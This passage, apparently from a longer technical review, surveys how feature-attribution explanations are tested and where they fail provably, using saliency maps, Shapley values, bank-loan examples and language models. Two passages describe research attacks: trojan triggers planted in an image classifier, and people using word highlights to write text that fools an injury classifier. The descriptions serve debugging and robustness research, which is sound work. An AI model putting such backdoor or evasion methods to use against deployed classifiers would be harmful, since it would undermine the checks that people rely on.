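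Someone who saw a bird in one of these maps might well be satisfied. To show how little that proves, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, but its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation.

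A gradient map can trace the outline of a bird even when the network has learned nothing about birds. In a network with a single layer of random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. Across a patch of plain sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, and the outline appears in the map.

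Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such networks can only memorise, and these got more than 95% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives the same map for one of these networks as for a network trained on the real labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to labels. The plain gradient's maps differed a lot between the two networks, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

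Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against treating the randomisation test as the main way to choose between methods, as some researchers had done. They found that its results conflicted badly with those of another kind of test. Guided Backpropagation and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) both did poorly when the team randomised the network. LRP divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. When the team instead blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in the output, both methods did much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Most of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had a reason to defend it, but their main arguments hold for any method.

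They prove that noise gets excellent marks. A common way to compare two maps, A and B, is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the whole factor is small, so the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore come out near the top. Gradients in deep networks look a good deal like noise, which helps to explain why the plain gradient does so well.

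Binder and colleagues also show that a partly random network has a lot in common with the original. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, trained or random, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the old ones, so a map that changed a lot would have been less faithful than one that changed little.

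They advise using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomising the network affects the map. If two methods both pass, the one whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

Even as a yes-or-no test, randomisation can still reveal flaws in new methods. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights and apply LRP to the pair, a method they call SplitLRP. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier, SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. Their explanation is that the non-negative weights make gradients so large that changes in the last few layers hardly matter.

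A different measure of similarity could have hidden the failure. The SSIM between old and new maps was 0.45 to 0.56 for SplitLRP and 0.58 for Integrated Gradients, so SplitLRP looks more sensitive by that measure.

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, ran the test on a classifier that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. These are the average rank correlations between old and new maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves:

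| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifying layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| That layer and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Those and four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad only partly fails the test. Its maps change when the randomisation extends to earlier layers, but they depend little on the layer that converts detected features into a disease label.

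An agronomist may want to know whether a classifier used the diseased parts of a leaf. SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue, as estimated from leaf colour, in 62% of pictures, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But diseased spots differ from healthy leaf in colour and texture, so a method that mostly followed contrast in the picture would also find them, whatever the classifier had used. The higher rate is therefore not enough to show that SmoothGrad is the better guide.

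Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad among the methods that pass, but they treat each result as a fact about one implementation on one dataset rather than about the formula. They call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. A program could pass without explaining anything if it used the model's weights as the seed for a random pattern, because the pattern would change completely whenever the weights did.

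### Deleting the top-scored features

One way to test an attribution map is to blank out the pixels it scores highest and see how far the model's output falls. A deletion test does this a few pixels at a time, highest score first, and plots the output. If the map is faithful, the curve should drop quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order.

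Only the order of the scores affects the curve. At the bank, all six methods ranked income above years in the job, so they would get the same mark even though their scores differ.

A stricter test uses the numbers too. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called *infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues. The tester changes the input in various ways, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that really happens, and averages the squared errors. For the refused applicant, there are three ways to set something to zero. The last three columns of this table add up the scores of whatever has gone:

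| Removed | Actual fall | Occlusion (8, 6) | Shapley values (5, 3) | LIME (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Years | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Which method scores best depends largely on which features the tester removes. The average squared error is 4 for LIME, 6 for Shapley values and 12 for occlusion. But occlusion has no error if the tester only removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values have none if the tester always removes both features.

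Deletion is also hard to interpret when features duplicate each other. Suppose another bank rates applicants on salary and on savings and uses whichever rating is higher, so that f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). An applicant has a rating of 1 on both, and the baseline is (0, 0). For her salary, occlusion gives

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

and it gives 0 for her savings in the same way. The attributions are (0, 0), although her score is 1. For the Shapley values, whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

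Occlusion correctly shows that removing either feature alone would not have changed her score, and Shapley values correctly show that the score depended on the two features together. A deletion test can't decide between the two methods, because the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second, whichever feature goes first.

Photographs contain a lot of this kind of duplication. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, note that a pixel can strongly affect the output even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image. They search instead for a small region that preserves the output when they replace the rest of the image with blurred and distorted copies of itself. Even the question of which inputs are enough can have two right answers. At the second bank, either the applicant's salary or her savings would be enough.

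A more serious problem for deletion tests is that a picture with pixels removed is unlike anything the network was trained on. The output may fall because the network has lost information it was using, or because it handles damaged pictures badly. Hooker and colleagues took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, but the first network had never learned to use it in that form.

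The holes left by deleting pixels can make even a random map score well. In Zimmermann and Loho's deletion tests on VGG16, where a higher score is better, removing pixels in random order scored 0.20. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, scored 0.13, and a map that marked exactly where the object was scored 0.09. Pixels missing from all over a picture apparently disrupt the network more than a missing patch does. SplitLRP scored as high as 0.30, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.26, with the same settings that made its maps almost independent of the network's last three layers.

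As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues propose *ROAR* (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the new network does badly, the missing pixels probably carried information that it couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

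"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The test ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed.

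On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. The test requires a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues had to make 540 damaged datasets and train five networks on each.

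Another drawback of retraining is that the network under test is no longer the one that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point about ROAR, treating its scores as evidence more about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular model. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and home ownership is closely correlated with income. If we delete income from the records and train a new model, it will use home ownership and do nearly as well. We would then wrongly conclude that income didn't matter to the original model, which used nothing else. A fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence about a feature's importance than the lack of one. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundant features, which is one reason they test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop.

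ROAR also seems to reward smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduces InputIBA, which did slightly worse than Grad-CAM under ROAR on a set of small images. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the model, but neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so a retrained network can probably compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a missing patch. Deletion without retraining seems to have the opposite bias.

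Unsurprisingly, metrics with biases like these disagree. On the crop-disease classifier, SmoothGrad did better at deletion (0.29 against 0.39, where lower is better) and Grad-CAM did better at insertion (0.78 against 0.76, where higher is better). Saini and Manikandan note that these scores also depend on how sensitive a model is to damaged pictures, so they don't use the scores to compare explanations across models. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method that scores highest on one metric often scores lowest on another. An automated judge of explanations that relied on a single such metric would have the same biases, and users couldn't detect them from the score.

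### Planting a flaw

Researchers who train a model to depend on a feature they have chosen know roughly what an accurate attribution should identify. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such flaws, known as *trojans*, in an ImageNet classifier. For one of them, they pasted a smiley-face emoji into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label to "bullfrog". The network then classified 96% of new pictures with the emoji as "bullfrog", whatever else they showed. Together, the 12 flaws lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 percentage points.

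They then tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task. Each method explained a picture with a patch already pasted into it, and they measured how well the resulting map correlated with the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

Stephen Casper also scored the 16 methods by the average distance between each map and a correct answer with 1 on every pixel of the patch and 0 everywhere else. By this measure, most methods usually scored better than the edge detector, but all except one almost always scored worse than a blank map of zeros. The exception was a fairly simple method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper.

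An attribution map can lose to a blank map and still show a person where the patch is. The planted patches were 64 pixels square in pictures 224 pixels square, so a patch covers about 8% of a picture. A blank map is wrong only in that area, so its average error is 0.08. A map that gave the patch a perfect 1 and everything else 0.1 would have an average error of 0.09 and would lose, even though anyone could easily see the patch on it. Casper concedes that a map doesn't have to match the patch exactly to tell a person that the patch matters. But he considers the blank map a low bar, since a method could beat it by highlighting a single pixel of the patch and nothing else.

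The correlation measure doesn't have this weakness, since the map in the example would get a perfect correlation of 1. The poor results against the edge detector on this measure are therefore more worrying. But the patch's position isn't quite the same as what the network uses, because the network might be reacting only to the emoji's eyes. Casper and colleagues also designed some patches to work on only one kind of picture, such as a green star that makes the network classify wallets as orangutans. In that case, the wallet is also part of the reason for the classification.

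When testing an attribution method with a planted feature, it helps to confirm first that the model uses that feature. For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure from Bastings and colleagues, who plant telltale words in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on them, and then check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top.

Julius Adebayo and other colleagues have used planted flaws to study how attribution can help someone debug a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they found that attribution could reveal a classifier's reliance on the background of its pictures, but couldn't reliably identify training examples with the wrong label. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they considered users who don't know what flaw to look for. The methods worked poorly for these users,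 especially if the flaw was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution could also point to a planted feature that the model didn't rely on.

These results are consistent because someone who already suspects the emoji can check whether it is bright on the map, but a person with no suspicion sees several bright areas and has no reason to single out the right one. A test that tells the examiner where the patch is will therefore make a method look more useful than it would be in practice.

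### Would looking at examples do just as well?

A method could pass all of these tests and still be of little use. Casper and colleagues argue that attribution can only describe how a model handles inputs its user already has. For example, a smiley-face emoji might make a model label pictures as bullfrogs. If no picture in the test set contains the emoji, no saliency map will reveal its effect. If some do, the user can look at the pictures mislabelled as bullfrogs and see that they all contain a smiley face. Casper and colleagues also cite a task in which attribution did worse than examples from the data.

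They prefer tools that construct an input from scratch to produce a given output, so that the user can see what triggers that output. They tested seven existing tools of this kind. The tools did better than the attribution methods with less information, but still had plenty of room for improvement.

The argument is strong for flaws that are common and easy to see. Adebayo's results with blurred backgrounds suggest that attribution also tends to fail when a person would struggle to spot the flaw unaided. It is therefore a weak defence of attribution that a map might suggest where to look when the telltale feature is one small detail among many.

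A better reply is that Casper's argument concerns engineers, who have a test set and want to find faults in a model. The refused applicant has no test set, and a folder of other people's applications wouldn't tell her why she got an 8. She needs an account of her own case. Attribution may not give her a useful one, but the argument doesn't show that it can't.

Casper also concedes one case in which attribution helped people learn something new about a model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to detect passages of fiction in which somebody gets hurt, and paid people to write injuries it would miss. Their tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's output and suggested replacements. Before any extra training to resist such attacks, fooling the classifier took about 13 minutes with the tool and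 20 minutes without it. The highlights therefore helped people find failures that weren't in the data.

This is a counterexample to the claim that attribution adds nothing to looking at examples, but a narrow one. The tool suggested replacements as well as highlighting words, so attribution may deserve only part of the credit. Its users also put in a lot of work, and they altered an existing passage a little at a time, which kept the search close to the data. Casper thinks an automated version could help diagnose models. A program could do much of the checking by running the classifier on each rewritten passage to see whether the classification changes, but someone would still have to judge whether anybody in the passage gets hurt.

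## What can attribution be proved unable to tell us?

Several theorems limit what a reader can infer from attribution scores. A theorem can cover every model of a certain kind, including models nobody has trained yet, whereas scrambling a network or deleting input pixels can show only that an attribution method fails on the networks tested. One of the broadest theorems, from Bilodeau and colleagues, applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

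### One score, two opposite models

Three hypothetical banks use models whose only input is income, in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant's income is 5, and the baseline is 0. The table gives each model's output at four incomes, and the output changes linearly between them.

| | Income 0 | Income 4 | Income 5 | Income 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
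| Second bank | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Third bank | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(5) − f(0). This is 8 at the first two banks, although a raise would help her at one and hurt her at the other. It is 0 at the third bank, where a raise would help her exactly as much as at the first.

A Shapley value close to zero doesn't in general show that a feature has no effect, but people do draw that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

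The same construction works for any number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues start with any attribution and any model behaviour near the applicant's value. They keep that behaviour within a distance δ of her value and extend the model outside that interval with a straight line, whose slope they adjust to produce the chosen attribution. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's average output over the baseline, so changing the slope changes the attribution without changing the model near the applicant. Their models have no interactions between features, so linearity lets them set each feature's score separately.

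The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval around the applicant, which an all-black image or a set of training data will normally do. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the tilted ones. Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, can represent any function made of straight pieces.

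Bilodeau and colleagues state their result as a limit on hypothesis tests. The reader has to choose between a null hypothesis, say that the output falls as income rises, and an alternative, that it rises. She sees only the attributions, φ, and her decision rule h(φ) is the probability that she rejects the null. Her *specificity* is her chance of being right when the null is true, and her *sensitivity* is her chance of being right when the alternative is true. Each is a worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

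specificity = min over null models of 1 − h(φ)

sensitivity = min over alternative models of h(φ)

The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

To prove it, take two models with the same attributions, one for which the null is true and one for which it is false. The reader can't tell them apart, so she rejects the null with the same probability h for both. She is right about the first with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h, which add up to 1. Tossing a coin or always rejecting the null gives the same total. Therefore no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

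The plain gradient does better on very local questions because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can show whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output, whereas complete and linear methods can fail to show this.

### A wrong sign about 30% of the time

An obvious reply is that the theorem concerns worst cases, and nobody would train a model as perverse as the second bank's. To address it, Bilodeau and colleagues look at average performance on some very simple curves, too simple for the theorem to cover. One family is

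f(x) = ax² − x

Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is a distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The output is a − 1 and the average output over the baseline is 0.6a, so

attribution = (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

slope = 2a − 1

When a = 1, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1. Both numbers are correct. The curve x² − x climbs after its lowest point at x = 0.5, so at x = 1 the output is rising but still below the baseline average. A negative attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would lower the output.

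The two signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If we draw a at random from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time, so the attribution gives the right sign about 70% of the time. Always guessing that the output falls, without looking at the attribution, would be right 69% of the time, because the slope is negative whenever a is below 0.5.

### Results on trained networks

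Training might still steer real networks away from the awkward cases. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five standard tables of data, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three standard collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 examples per network.

To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output at 20 points. The recourse question was whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or when it went down. The spurious-feature question was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different cut-offs.

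SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum value, but a user could not have known this beforehand. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be simple enough for the slope at one point to hold across the neighbourhood.

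The image results are less damaging than they look because they concern single pixels, and few people use a saliency map to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. A map could fail at that and still show that a network used the dog's face. With tabular data, people naturally ask about single features, so the failures there are harder to dismiss.

### Advice that has to jump

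*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method, including those that give up completeness or linearity, and to counterfactual explanations.

An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if its scores point towards a change that would get the person what they want whenever such a change is within reach. It is *robust* if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump, so that similar people get similar explanations. For some continuous models, no method can meet both requirements.

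Even f(x) = x² is such a model. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Only an increase works if x is above 0.75, only a decrease works if x is below −0.75, and either works in between. The attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad's score for this function is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

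A website for Dutch railway cards kept rejecting Tim van Erven's photograph, and he couldn't work out why. Fokkema and colleagues turned this into an example in which a program squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough. When the two averages are equal, darkening the background would help, but the gradient is zero at every pixel. The attribution maps for one rejected picture would not have helped van Erven. The gradient methods gave a blank map, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score.

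A jump in the advice can be harmless. For the squared function, one user is told to go up and a nearly identical user to go down, and both will succeed. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should come first when the two requirements conflict. But two similar applicants who compare their letters might reasonably think the bank is being arbitrary.

A model avoids the conflict if its accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Every refused applicant then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which changes gradually as the applicant's inputs change. This is true of the bank that lends when x₁x₂ + x₁ is at least 10, but not of the bank that goes by the higher of a salary rating and a savings rating, because a refused applicant with equal ratings has two nearest accepted inputs, one reached by raising each rating.

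Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could return a set of options instead of a single list of scores. That applicant's letter would then say that raising either rating would work. Another applicant with slightly different ratings could get nearly the same letter, even if her single best option was different.

### Twin features

Suppose a bank's records contain both monthly and annual salary. One network may learn to use only the monthly figure, and another only the annual one. Both give every real applicant the same score, but marginal Shapley values attribute the score to monthly salary in the first network and annual salary in the second.

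Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a theorem on this kind of case. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles inside a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two importance scores swapped as well. The theorem concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, rather than to one output, and three properties that a ranking might have:

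- *Faithful*: it follows the model's own scores.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model trained on the data.
- *Complete*: it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

No ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking has to put one of the twins first, say the monthly salary. A stable ranking must then also put the monthly salary first for the model that uses only the annual salary, which contradicts that model's scores. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

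Exact twins are an extreme case, in which retraining is equally likely to rank either one higher. But Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The size of the effect depends on the type of model. Lasso, a kind of linear regression that drops unneeded features, tends to keep one twin and give the other no weight. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, Caraker and colleagues' basic theory predicts that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 will get 5.3 times as much importance as the other. In experiments, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth.

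One proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train many models and average their attribution scores. With at least 25 models, rankings flipped less than 1% of the time, and features that were exact duplicates tied. The average describes which features models trained on this data tend to use, which may be what a scientist wants to know. It is less suitable for an applicant who was refused, because a single model refused her and may not resemble the average.

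### Objections to Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values is a "catch-22". Conditional values depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. At the two-feature bank, the refused applicant's scores were 5 for income and 3 for years in the job. If a second column repeats the number of years, and knowing one copy means knowing both, income gets 6 and each copy gets 1. The total for years falls from 3 to 2, although the bank treats every real applicant as it did before. In a discrimination audit, the result could depend on whether the auditor counts a perfect stand-in for race as a separate feature.

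If the model doesn't use a copy of a feature, the copy's marginal value is zero. But Kumar and colleagues object that marginal values involve impossible inputs, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in the job, and so depend on the model's outputs for cases unlike any in its training data.

Another objection applies to both versions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5. This split is reasonable because the product needs both factors, but it doesn't show that adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the second raises it by only 1.

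A feature may also have a high attribution score when no change to it would raise the output. Take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with a baseline drawn from a standard normal distribution. A person at x = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so the feature scores +2. Any change to x would lower her output, though she might take the positive score to mean that increasing x would help.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values match the way people explain things. In an example they take from Miller, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. One beetle lives at that temperature and has both mutations. People prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Shapley values have to divide the credit among all three. If the baseline is a beetle that lives at a different temperature and has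 neither mutation, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. These scores rank the temperature first, as people do, but they don't show that it was the only necessary condition.

Another line of criticism uses a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example for a model that outputs real numbers.

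For example, a bank might lend to all homeowners, but to renters only if they have no debts. A homeowner with debts is guaranteed a loan because she owns a home, so her debts are logically irrelevant. But if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, her Shapley values are 3/8 for the home and −1/8 for the debts.

The −1/8 arises because debts lower an applicant's chances when the bank doesn't yet know whether she owns a home, and Shapley values average over such situations. The score is misleading only if the applicant takes it to mean that her debts counted against her in this decision, but most people would probably read it that way.

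### Simple models and new foundations

All of these problems shrink or disappear when the model is a plain weighted sum of independent features. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture that if a model has a useful explanation for every input, it must already be simple.

To make this precise, they ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the model's output and what type of model it is. An explanation rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. They call it *informative* if the remaining models form a less complex family, measured by how well the family can fit random noise. A gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have the right slope at one point and take almost any value a short distance away. Counterfactual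 explanations are also uninformative for this class of functions, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP becomes informative when the trees are known to be shallow.

This standard suits an auditor better than an applicant. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of $25,000, she learns something true and useful, even if she can't say how the model treats anyone else.

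Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could state how simple or robust their model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for all similar inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP scores can be stable across similar inputs only where the model itself is stable, because SHAP is complete. In one of the paper's examples, people of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs, so one person's value would have been a poor guide to how the model treated age.

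*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. It also proves that an explanation of one region can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate there.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual axioms are the problem and propose rebuilding attribution without most of them. They keep linearity but drop completeness, along with the rule that a feature the model ignores must score zero. They start with a model that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside, which is so simple that its explanation seems clear. Sums of such models can approximate any continuous model, so once they have chosen how to score features for a single box, they can add up the boxes' scores to score the whole model.

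One natural choice for the box leads to an existing method called partial dependence, which scores a feature by averaging the output over all values of the other features. Suppose that incomes and years in the job at the two-feature bank are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Applicants with an income of 2 score 12 on average, those with 3 years in the job score 20, and all applicants together average 30. From these averages, the refused applicant can see that her income is the weaker part of her application.

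Each of these numbers has a clear meaning, which is an improvement, but they don't solve the problem of the three banks. When a model has only one feature, there is nothing to average over, so the score is the model's output, which would be 8 at all three banks.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone with access to the three banks' models could settle the matter by running each on an income of 5.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying if the user can say exactly what they want to know.

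They work out the cost for the question of whether a feature has any effect nearby. The user picks n random values within a distance δ of the current one, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever changes. If the feature has no effect, the output never changes, so the specificity is 1. If it does have an effect, suppose that it changes the output by at least ε somewhere in the range, and that the output can't change by more than L for each unit of the feature. The output must then also differ at all points within ε/L of that place, so each query has a fair chance of landing on one. The resulting formula is

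sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose we want to detect a 1% change in output when a feature moves by up to 5%, and L is 1. Each query then succeeds with probability 2 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises steeply if several features can change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of 90% would take roughly 20,000 queries. With 20 features, the same formula gives more than 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case, unless the user knows more about the model.

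For a handful of features, this compares well with attribution, which also works by running the model. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP from 500 sampled subsets of features and 100 baseline examples, which can take 50,000 runs of the model for one explanation. They answered their recourse questions correctly with 20 runs per feature.

Direct querying doesn't show a developer which features to test. A developer who has never thought of watermarks won't test for them, and a photograph has far too many combinations of pixels to try them all. An attribution might still help by suggesting a few features to query, since a bad suggestion would only waste some runs. The theorems allow this use, although they rule out treating the scores as answers.

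Once somebody has chosen the features, the range and the size of change that matters, a program can run the test. Those choices need some care. At the two-feature bank, a test for any 1% change would find that both income and years matter, which the refused applicant could have guessed. She needs the program to look for changes she could make that would bring her score to 10.

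## What does attribution show about large language models?

The bank's two-feature model returns a single number, so it is clear which output an attribution should explain. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

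Suppose another bank gives a language model an applicant's file, and the model writes, "I recommend refusing the loan because her income is low." An attribution could explain the token "refusing", the clause about income or the whole sentence, and these explanations may differ. Once the text contains "refusing", the word "because" is likely whatever the file contains, and "low" may depend more on "refusing" than on the income figure.

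The features can also be of several kinds, such as the file's tokens, its sentences or parts of the network. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sentences because tokens are ambiguous outside their sentences. For example, the token "missed" suggests the opposite of what "she has never missed a payment" means.

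### Scores for tokens

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all work on language models. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a method can add up the scores of those numbers to get one score per token.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their own method, LTP, uses the fact that such a network adds each layer's output to a running total. The network's last step compares this total with a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a closer match gives that token a higher *logit*, the raw score from which the model computes its probability. LTP takes the direction for the answer and carries it back through the layers, using linear approximations for the nonlinear steps. This gives a direction t at each input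 position, and the token there, with embedding x, gets the score

S = x · t

One run forward and one run backward are enough to score every token, and every internal component too.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the methods by replacing some embeddings with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct answer. The table shows how much of that probability remained as they varied the number of tokens. A good method should have low numbers when its top tokens are removed and high numbers when only its top tokens are kept.

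| Method | Questions about a passage: top tokens removed | Only top tokens kept | Film reviews: top tokens removed | Only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Average attention | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| LTP | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |

The plain gradient did about as well as random scores. The other methods did much better on questions about a passage, where the answer often depends on a few words. On film reviews, where the model had to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, even LTP's deletions left most of the probability in place. A reviewer who hates a film usually says so in several sentences, so the model can reach the same answer from the remaining text. Such duplication is as normal in long texts as in photographs, so a small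 effect from deleting a word is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

### When random scores win

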